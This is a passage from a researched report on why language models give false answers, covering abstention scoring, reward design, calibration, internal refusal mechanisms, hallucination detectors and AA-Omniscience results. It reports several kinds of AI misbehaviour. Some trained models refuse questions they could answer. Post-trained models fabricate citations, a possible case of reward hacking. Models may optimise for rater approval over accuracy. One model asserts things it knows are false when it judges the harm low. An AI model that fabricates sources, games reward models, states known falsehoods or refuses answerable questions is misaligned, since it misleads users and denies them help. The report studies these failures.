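| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also withheld some right answers, which lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy would leave it out.

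Next, they stated the scoring rule in each question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The check now improved every model's score at every threshold. With a penalty of 1, the gains ranged from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for GPT-5. Even without the check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score at that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question. If a model answers a share $c$ of the questions and is right on a share $a$ of those answers, its score is

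$$c\,[a-L(1-a)] = c\,(1+L)(a-t),$$

which is negative exactly when $a<t$. So each model was right on fewer than 75% of the answers it chose to give at the first of these penalties, and on fewer than 90% at the second, although the instructions had told it to abstain below those levels. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough.

The experiment has two weaknesses. When wrong answers carry no penalty, the instructions forbid abstention, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers. The replacement's gains of 1 or 2 points therefore don't show that the original check improves accuracy. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows that scoring can change which version of a system looks better, but it doesn't test whether scoring changes what models learn.

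### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Models have done worse in other tests of stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. This differs from the SimpleQA result, perhaps because the models were different or because people rarely leave a mathematics problem blank.

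When a model does abstain more, it may be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

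Knowing how likely they were to be right would not alone have helped these models, because they failed to apply the stated rule even when they were given the probability. Moon tested this by showing them a candidate answer, telling them its probability of being correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain under the rule. On a scale where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037.

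The four frontier models did respond to the threshold, so Moon's result may not carry over to larger systems. But anyone who uses open rubrics should check both how often the model abstains and whether it abstains more when the penalty is higher. A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model by withholding answers in which the model expresses low confidence. Moon reports that this improved scores in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), even though the models' own abstention hardly changed with the penalty.

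### Training that rewards abstention

The most direct test of the incentive explanation is to train the same model with different rewards. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with two small models, comparing a right-or-wrong reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else) with a three-way reward (+1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong).

Their training method generates several responses to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know". The right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so training doesn't favor either. The three-way reward gives "I don't know" a higher score than the false answer, so training makes it more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest.

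Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 32% of questions correctly and 53% incorrectly, and abstained on 15%, on average across four benchmarks without retrieval. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 37%, but also raised wrong answers to 63% and eliminated abstention. Training with the three-way reward left accuracy at 31% and cut wrong answers to about 21%. With retrieved documents, the model trained with the three-way reward got 44% right and 19% wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 52% right and 48% wrong. These models are small and old, but the results are good evidence for the incentive explanation because only the reward differed between the two trained versions.

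The accuracy a developer gives up depends on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with several different penalties. With no penalty, the model was wrong on 11.4% of problems and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and its accuracy fell from about 89% to 63%. It lost roughly three correct answers for every error it avoided. That is a good trade if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but a bad one for homework help.

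When a model refuses to answer, the system can pass the question to a less cautious model. A chain of Mohamadi and colleagues' models, ordered from most to least cautious, reached 90% accuracy on these problems with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. The last model still guesses, so the chain recovers accuracy lost to refusals more than it prevents errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

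### When training produces too many refusals

Penalties can also teach a model to refuse everything, as a penalty of 20 did in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a model can get stuck. Suppose it answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where training adjusts the number $v$ and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. If the model starts out answering nearly every question and loses points on average, training lowers $v$. Because the model uses many of the same parameters for all questions, $v$ also falls on questions it can answer correctly.

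The size of each adjustment is proportional to $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which is close to zero once the model almost never answers. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, but this term contains the same factor, so its pull fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart. Che and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that, within ten training steps, it had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

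They suggest making the model answer every question during training and state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Training rewards correct answers and scores the confidence by $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score is highest on average when $c$ equals the true probability of being right. The finished product withholds answers whose confidence falls below the threshold. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration, and the models answered more questions than under the penalty.

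Other fixes keep abstention in training but adjust its reward. *KARL* (2026) attributes the "abstention trap" to early training, when groups of responses often contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always looks best. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining at one minus the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly, with a further correction if the model starts abstaining too much or too little.

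Even without a collapse, the gains may be hard to reproduce. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent improvement, though each run used only 504 questions. They had more success with a separately trained selector that decides whether to release the model's answer. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, the selector released 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's confidence released 20%, of which 23% were wrong. On another set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still scored worse than abstaining every time, so learning when to abstain on one kind of question evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement on another.

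### Can a model know when to abstain?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation altogether. It argues that a language model cannot detect when its output lacks a basis in fact, so abstention is just another pattern of words learned from training data. If so, better benchmarks might change how often a model abstains, but couldn't teach it when to abstain.

The NQ-Open result gives this objection some support, but models clearly have some internal signs of uncertainty. If they had no usable information about their own errors, GPT-5-mini should have done about as well on the questions it declined as on those it answered, but it did far worse. Wei and colleagues' model cut its wrong answers by more than half while losing only about one point of accuracy, which would be very unlikely if it were abstaining at random. What these signs are, and how far they can be trusted,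 is a separate question.

### Would users rather have a guess?

A more practical objection is that people want answers. Few would keep using an assistant that declined 63% of their questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, and a guess can be useful to someone who can check it quickly. This is consistent with the incentive argument, because when errors do little harm, $L$ is small and the threshold is low, so the model should guess. A model can also say that it is guessing, or give the part it knows, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an invented date, but right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for either.

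Users don't tell a chatbot how much harm an error could do. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests, and that tests with unstated scoring are more realistic in this respect. Even a model that follows stated scoring rules perfectly would have to infer from an ordinary question whether the user is checking trivia or choosing a drug dose.

Human raters may also reward qualities other than accuracy. In post-training, developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that language models learn to earn high scores from such reward models through confidence and fluency instead of accuracy, and that using another language model as the judge makes this worse. If so, correcting the benchmarks would not remove an important source of guessing.

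Fake citations are a good test case because they look as convincing as real ones until somebody checks them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on superficial features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations.

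This seems consistent with raters rewarding answers that seem well supported. But before collecting the data, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it didn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to provide sources they didn't have. On whether the reward causes the fabrication, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because the study didn't change the reward during training.

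Wei and colleagues' comparison included models before and after training with human feedback. After training, the share of wrong answers was up to 5 percentage points higher without retrieval and up to 5 points lower with it. These changes are small compared with the effect of the three-way reward. So preference training does little to stop guessing on factual questions, though this comparison doesn't show that it is the main cause. The obvious remedy is to check the facts before rewarding an answer, which costs more than asking people which answer they like.

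### Has the scoring changed?

Developers have begun to report more than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score of correct answers minus wrong ones. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but do not quantify the differences.

Leaderboards have only partly changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company's overall index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test. The hallucination component measures how often a model abstains on questions it doesn't get right. Together, the two components discourage guesses that are unlikely to be right. For a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on half of the rest, one more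 guess raises the combined score only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right. But the index gives another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that it still marks only right or wrong, so a model loses nothing by guessing on those questions.

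## Does a model know when it does not know?

Rewarding a model for abstaining helps only if some signal distinguishes the questions it will get wrong from those it will get right. That signal could be the model's stated confidence, how much its answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question, or a pattern in its internal activity.

### How to measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 70% of the time on questions where it states 70% confidence (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*). To check this, a tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

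| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | none |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points too low |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of the difference, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin $b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\bigr| = 0.5(0.1)+0.3(0)+0.2(0.1)=0.07.$$

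Average confidence here is 69% and overall accuracy is 66%. Comparing only these averages would show a gap of just 3 points, because the overconfidence in the first bin partly cancels the underconfidence in the last.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. If the same model said "66%" about every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. The *Brier score* also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.207, but it would score 0.224 if it always said 66%.

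Early results were fairly encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can sometimes evaluate their own answers, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of such losses of calibration to rewards that only distinguish right from wrong. Companies often hide the probabilities their models assign to words, so most tests of commercial models now ask the model to include a confidence figure in its reply.

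### How well do current models state their confidence?

Whether a model knows when it does not know depends heavily on the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer is too little evidence to compare models with people in general.

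ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated of the 15. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, however, and Claude's score matches Gemini's to three decimal places. In fact, Claude understated its confidence in all four categories.

The same model has very different results on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. A February 2026 table in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with 34% accuracy and a calibration error of 46%. This version of calibration error squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root, so large differences count for more. When the test came out, models typically had errors above 80%. Nine of the current top ten models have published calibration errors, which range from 20% to 57%. The leader answers 55% of the questions correctly and has an error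 of 39%.

That is an improvement, but the test probably exaggerates how overconfident models are. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time got wrong, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. A model could be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still do badly on this test.

Good calibration on one task is also poor evidence of good calibration on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on reading charts, where its average confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy 97.1%. On questions about a folder of financial documents, it still stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents when the folder held only relevant ones, and underconfident on the charts. The document test has only 41 questions, Sánchez works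 for a company developing such audits, and several of the paper's conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found overconfidence when models judged whether a text contained a hallucination. GPT-6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points, and GPT-6 Luna's by 18. On one type of hallucination, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. Across the study's specialised judging models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%.

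More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after they solved a problem, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less calibrated on logic problems after working through them. So there is no single figure for how far to discount a model's stated confidence, and anyone who wants to rely on it has to measure it on their own kind of question.

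### What happens inside a model

As a language model processes a question, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for *features*, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous person's name.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described how features for known people and things affect refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a "cannot answer" response is active. When a name seems familiar, these features suppress this response, and the model answers. Kazei reports in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) that Ferrando and colleagues had already found that such features suppress refusals in Gemma 2.

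This mechanism can misfire because recognising a name is different from remembering a particular fact about the person. Suppose a chemist's name appears often in the training text, but the model has retained none of the titles of her papers. If a user asks for one, the familiar name suppresses the "cannot answer" response that a completely unknown name would have left in place, and the model makes up a title that sounds like chemistry.

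Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied a broader failure, in which models answer questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary information. They looked at the scores a model gives to possible first words of its reply. Let $z_c$ be the highest score among words that begin an answer, and $z_a$ the highest among words that begin an abstention. The margin

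$$\Delta = z_c - z_a$$

is positive when the model leans towards answering, and its sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

In ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin in favour of answering over abstaining was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. Yet it was at or above zero on 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models leaned towards answering these despite having some information that they should abstain. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5%. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. Making the first group ten times stronger almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but the models still answered many unanswerable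 questions even when the second group was made a thousand times stronger.

This differs from Anthropic's account, in which a model refuses by default and answers when it recognises a name. Both could be right, since the models differ and an unanswerable question may contain only familiar names. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, the models mostly switched from abstaining to answering, because those components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It is therefore too simple to describe the models as having a strong tendency to answer and a weak one to abstain.

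In very small models, refusal may have little to do with missing knowledge. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, and all 147 of the model's refusals concerned events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events named a year. On obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, the model was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused.

Kazei then altered the model's activations just before the first word of its reply. Pushing them in one direction made most of the model's false answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became complete refusals. Forcing the opening word worked equally well. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers intact. So this direction controls how the reply starts but does not hold the knowledge behind it.

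Kazei found no single feature for inventing an answer. The model seems to use its usual process for answering, even though it lacks the fact. *HalluSAE* (2026), however, links particular features to particular errors, such as replacing one number or name with another. Both findings can be true if models have features for specific errors but none for invention in general.

### Detecting hallucinations by asking again

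The simplest way to detect a hallucination is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. The two-answer check on SimpleQA described earlier is one version of this method. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but each extra answer takes time and costs money.

Counting identical answers would be too strict, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* deals with this in three steps. The tester samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is

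$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose the tester samples ten answers. If all ten mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If eight agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, $H$ is about 0.64. If all ten differ, $H$ is about 2.30. The tester flags the answers if $H$ exceeds a threshold.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If it gives the same false answer with probability $q$ each time, two independent attempts agree on that answer with probability $q^2$. At $q=0.3$ this happens 9% of the time, so the check catches most of these errors, but at $q=0.95$ it happens 90% of the time. Ten identical answers have zero entropy whether they are true or false, so sampling more answers won't help much when the model has learned a misconception or settled firmly on the wrong name.

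Rewording the question catches some of these errors. A second model may also disagree with the first, although models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, agreement among several models was better than semantic entropy at identifying unanswerable questions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over the ten models, semantic entropy scored about 0.53 and agreement among models about 0.67.

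This was a hard test for semantic entropy, which is designed to detect answers that vary arbitrarily. A model can respond to an unanswerable question with the same unsupported claim every time, or give varied answers to a question it could answer.

### Detecting hallucinations from internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions and record its activations, often just before the first word of the reply. They label each answer as right or wrong, train the classifier to predict the label from the activations, and test it on questions it hasn't seen. For Qwen3-1.7B, each layer supplies 2,048 numbers, which Kazei compressed to 16 before training the probe.

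Probes did much better than semantic entropy in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. HaMI, an existing detector that reads activations, had an average AUROC of about 0.84, and Nguyen and colleagues' own detector, which reads only the components involved in the decision to answer, reached 0.86. But both had trained on labelled examples from the same datasets, and sampling methods don't need such training. INSIDE, which also reads internal activity but measures how much the representations of repeated answers differ, scored only about 0.51. Like other agreement checks, it can miss a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, because there is little variation to measure.

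Kim and colleagues also found that, of the uncertainty signals they compared, internal signals were best at detecting errors that persist under every rewording. Agreement among answers was more useful for correcting errors that some rewording fixes. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", few persistent errors remained, and the seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of them. This figure is rough because the detectors varied widely.

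Users of commercial chatbots can't use probes because they can't see the model's activations. Developers can, but they have to check that a probe still works on new kinds of questions. In Kazei's experiments, probes that detect correct answers transferred well between datasets on Llama 3.2 3B but poorly on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

### Are the detection scores too high?

A detector's score depends on how the tester graded the answers. A crude grader searches each reply for the correct answer and marks the reply wrong if it isn't there, so "I don't know" counts as an error, just as a confident falsehood does. Suppose 60 abstentions and 40 falsehoods fail this test. A detector that flags every abstention and nothing else catches 60% of the "errors" but no hallucinations.

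The detectors in Kim and colleagues' tests flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident falsehoods. Kazei replaced crude text matching with a language model as judge, which sorts replies into correct, refused and wrong. This is an improvement, but the judge can also make mistakes. A second judge with web search was consistently stricter, though the two mostly agreed.

Scores can also be too high because the probe relies on clues in the question. If a test mixes easy old facts with recent events, a classifier can predict many errors just by detecting a recent year. Kazei says that published studies of probes often report accuracies of 80–90%, but that few check how well a classifier could do from the question alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correct answers beat the best classifier without access to the activations by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. On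 Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of quiz questions, so some models' activations do contain information about whether the model will answer correctly.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B did about as badly as the smaller Qwen model. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but incorrectly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe such a step. This training may have strengthened the signal, but a comparison of three model families isn't enough to confirm that.

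### From a signal to a warning

Even a good confidence signal helps the user only if it changes the reply. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it generates.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show that a model's output can use only part of the information in its network about whether to answer or abstain. When they followed each model's own preference between the two, the decision was correct about 69% of the time. A small classifier that read the same model's components raised this to 81% and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%.

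Showing users the model's word probabilities would be a poor way to indicate whether an answer is correct. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for all other responses, with a large overlap. These probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is, so refusals such as "I don't know" often had high probabilities too.

The probabilities a model states can also differ from its behavior. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly state that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time but don't produce heads at that rate when asked to simulate it. A stated confidence of 70% is likewise generated text, and it may not match the internal signals that a probe would find.

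Developers can also change how often a model answers without making it much better at choosing when to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. It also more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low, so a user may get no warning even when the model has the right answer.

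A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show the reader which sentences to check, and Hu and colleagues note that models often fail to mark the uncertain facts in such answers.

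## How often do models give false answers from memory?

A closed-book test gives a model questions but no documents, search engine or other tools, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training or abstain. On AA-Omniscience, a hard test of this kind, the leading model in December 2026 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Some other models make far fewer errors, mainly because they abstain more.

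### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, it narrowed a vague question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python documentation was last modified, because the date has no bearing on programming. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert could answer them, and Jackson and colleagues checked their difficulty by trying them on models from many companies.

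Each question has a short, exact answer. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model would need to check a table counts as not attempted. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't specify the size of the penalty.

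A language model grades the replies, and the instructions it is given in the 2025 paper produce some odd results. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" counts as incorrect, though few people would call that a hallucination. A reply with an admission of ignorance followed by two possible answers counts as not attempted, so a model can include a hedged guess without penalty.

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The three measures are

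$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and uses the familiar scoring rule with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it is easy to misread. A rate of 50% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are false.

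### The results in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, set to its maximum reasoning effort, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

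These numbers describe the same set of replies, but they answer different questions.

| What a user might ask | Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| How many of these questions can it answer? | Accuracy | 79% |
| How many will get a false answer? | Wrong-answer share | 12% |
| If it doesn't produce the right answer, how often does it produce a wrong one? | Hallucination rate | 57% |
| If it gives an answer, how likely is that answer to be right? | Correct answers as a share of correct and wrong ones | 87% |

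The lowest hallucination rates belong to two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, with about 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, they can't have given wrong answers to more than about 4% of the questions, a third of Claude's share. But they must also have answered fewer questions correctly. The three best net scores on the board (67, 65 and 64) all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, so neither Gemini model scores above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that limits accuracy to about 65%:

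$$c-0.04\,(100-c)\le 64 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c\le 65.4.$$

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a Gemini 4 model gets 65% right and 1.4% wrong, the best case this limit allows, it beats Claude whenever a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it gets only 50% right and 2% wrong, the harm has to be 2.9 times the good. Someone choosing a model for trivia would probably still pick Claude. Someone looking up drug interactions with no way to check the answers should probably pick Gemini or, better, use another source.

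### Why a small model can look so reliable

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Small networks store fewer facts, so the low rate must come from abstaining on most of the questions the model can't answer rather than from answering correctly.

Suppose such a model answers 5% of the questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 8% of the rest, which is 7.6% of the whole test. Its net score is −2.6, and about 60% of its answers are false. A model with a hallucination rate of 8% needs an accuracy above 7.4% to give more right answers than wrong ones.

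The hallucination rate is still useful to an engineer who can pass unanswered questions to a search tool or a larger model. Jackson and colleagues recommend models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates for such systems. The share of wrong answers and how often the answers given are right matter more to someone reading a single model's answers. Accuracy alone is enough when a person or program will check every answer, as when someone is trying to remember a name they would recognise on sight.

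The net score counts a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right one does good. Jackson and colleagues found this rather harsh, since a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest deducting half a point instead. For medical or legal work, though, even a full-point penalty may well be too lenient.

### What has changed since November 2025

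When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The best net score was 4.8. The table below shows the wrong-answer shares of four models, calculated from their published results.

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
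| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly, but the share of questions answered falsely was ten percentage points higher for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, but it still got more questions wrong than right.

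The scores of 4.8 and 67 are not directly comparable, because the test has changed. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The grading model is now GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models score lower on the new version, which suggests that the difference between 4.8 and 67 understates the improvement.

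There is also a bias in the other direction, because the original questions had to be difficult for the models of 2025, which lowers those models' scores more than those of later models. In an extreme case, two models each know the answers to a random half of the questions, and the tester removes every question that model A can answer. Model A then scores zero and model B about 50%, although they know equally much. The actual selection was much milder, and it seems very unlikely to explain a change from roughly one right answer per wrong answer to more than six.

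Anthropic's models and Google's seem to have improved in different ways. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 12% because the share not answered correctly, which includes abstentions, fell from 64% to 21%. The hallucination rate, the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, rose from 48% to about 57%. Perhaps the remaining questions are harder to recognise as gaps in the model's knowledge, since a familiar name can suppress a refusal and a model that knows more recognises more names.

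Google's models have changed most in how they behave when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which puts Gemini's rate at roughly 80% or higher. The two Gemini 4 models have rates of about 4%. The change of version can't account for a difference of that size, so the drop is evidence that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

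### SimpleQA

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers and gives no points for abstaining, a scoring method proposed in the paper that introduced SimpleQA. SimpleQA has the advantage of a stable set of questions, but its results are usually quoted as accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

When Kalai and colleagues tested four models with prompts that didn't mention scoring, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of questions correctly and 28% incorrectly. That is a hallucination rate of about 97% by AA-Omniscience's definition, because the model guessed on nearly every question it didn't get right. It was also by far the most knowledgeable of the four. The rate was about 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5.

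Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of only 64% on AA-Omniscience, which invites models to admit ignorance. Other tests use different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The hallucination rate depends on the instructions as well as the model, and a low rate on a test that encourages abstention may not carry over to a chat where nobody has told the model it can abstain.

Older tests like SimpleQA also tend to become less informative as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models now reach near-top scores within months on tests intended to stay difficult for years. Once the best models know nearly all the answers, a growing share of the questions they miss are ambiguous or have errors in the answer key, so a hallucination rate calculated from those questions is a poor measure of how often the models give false answers.

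### Subject, language, size and effort

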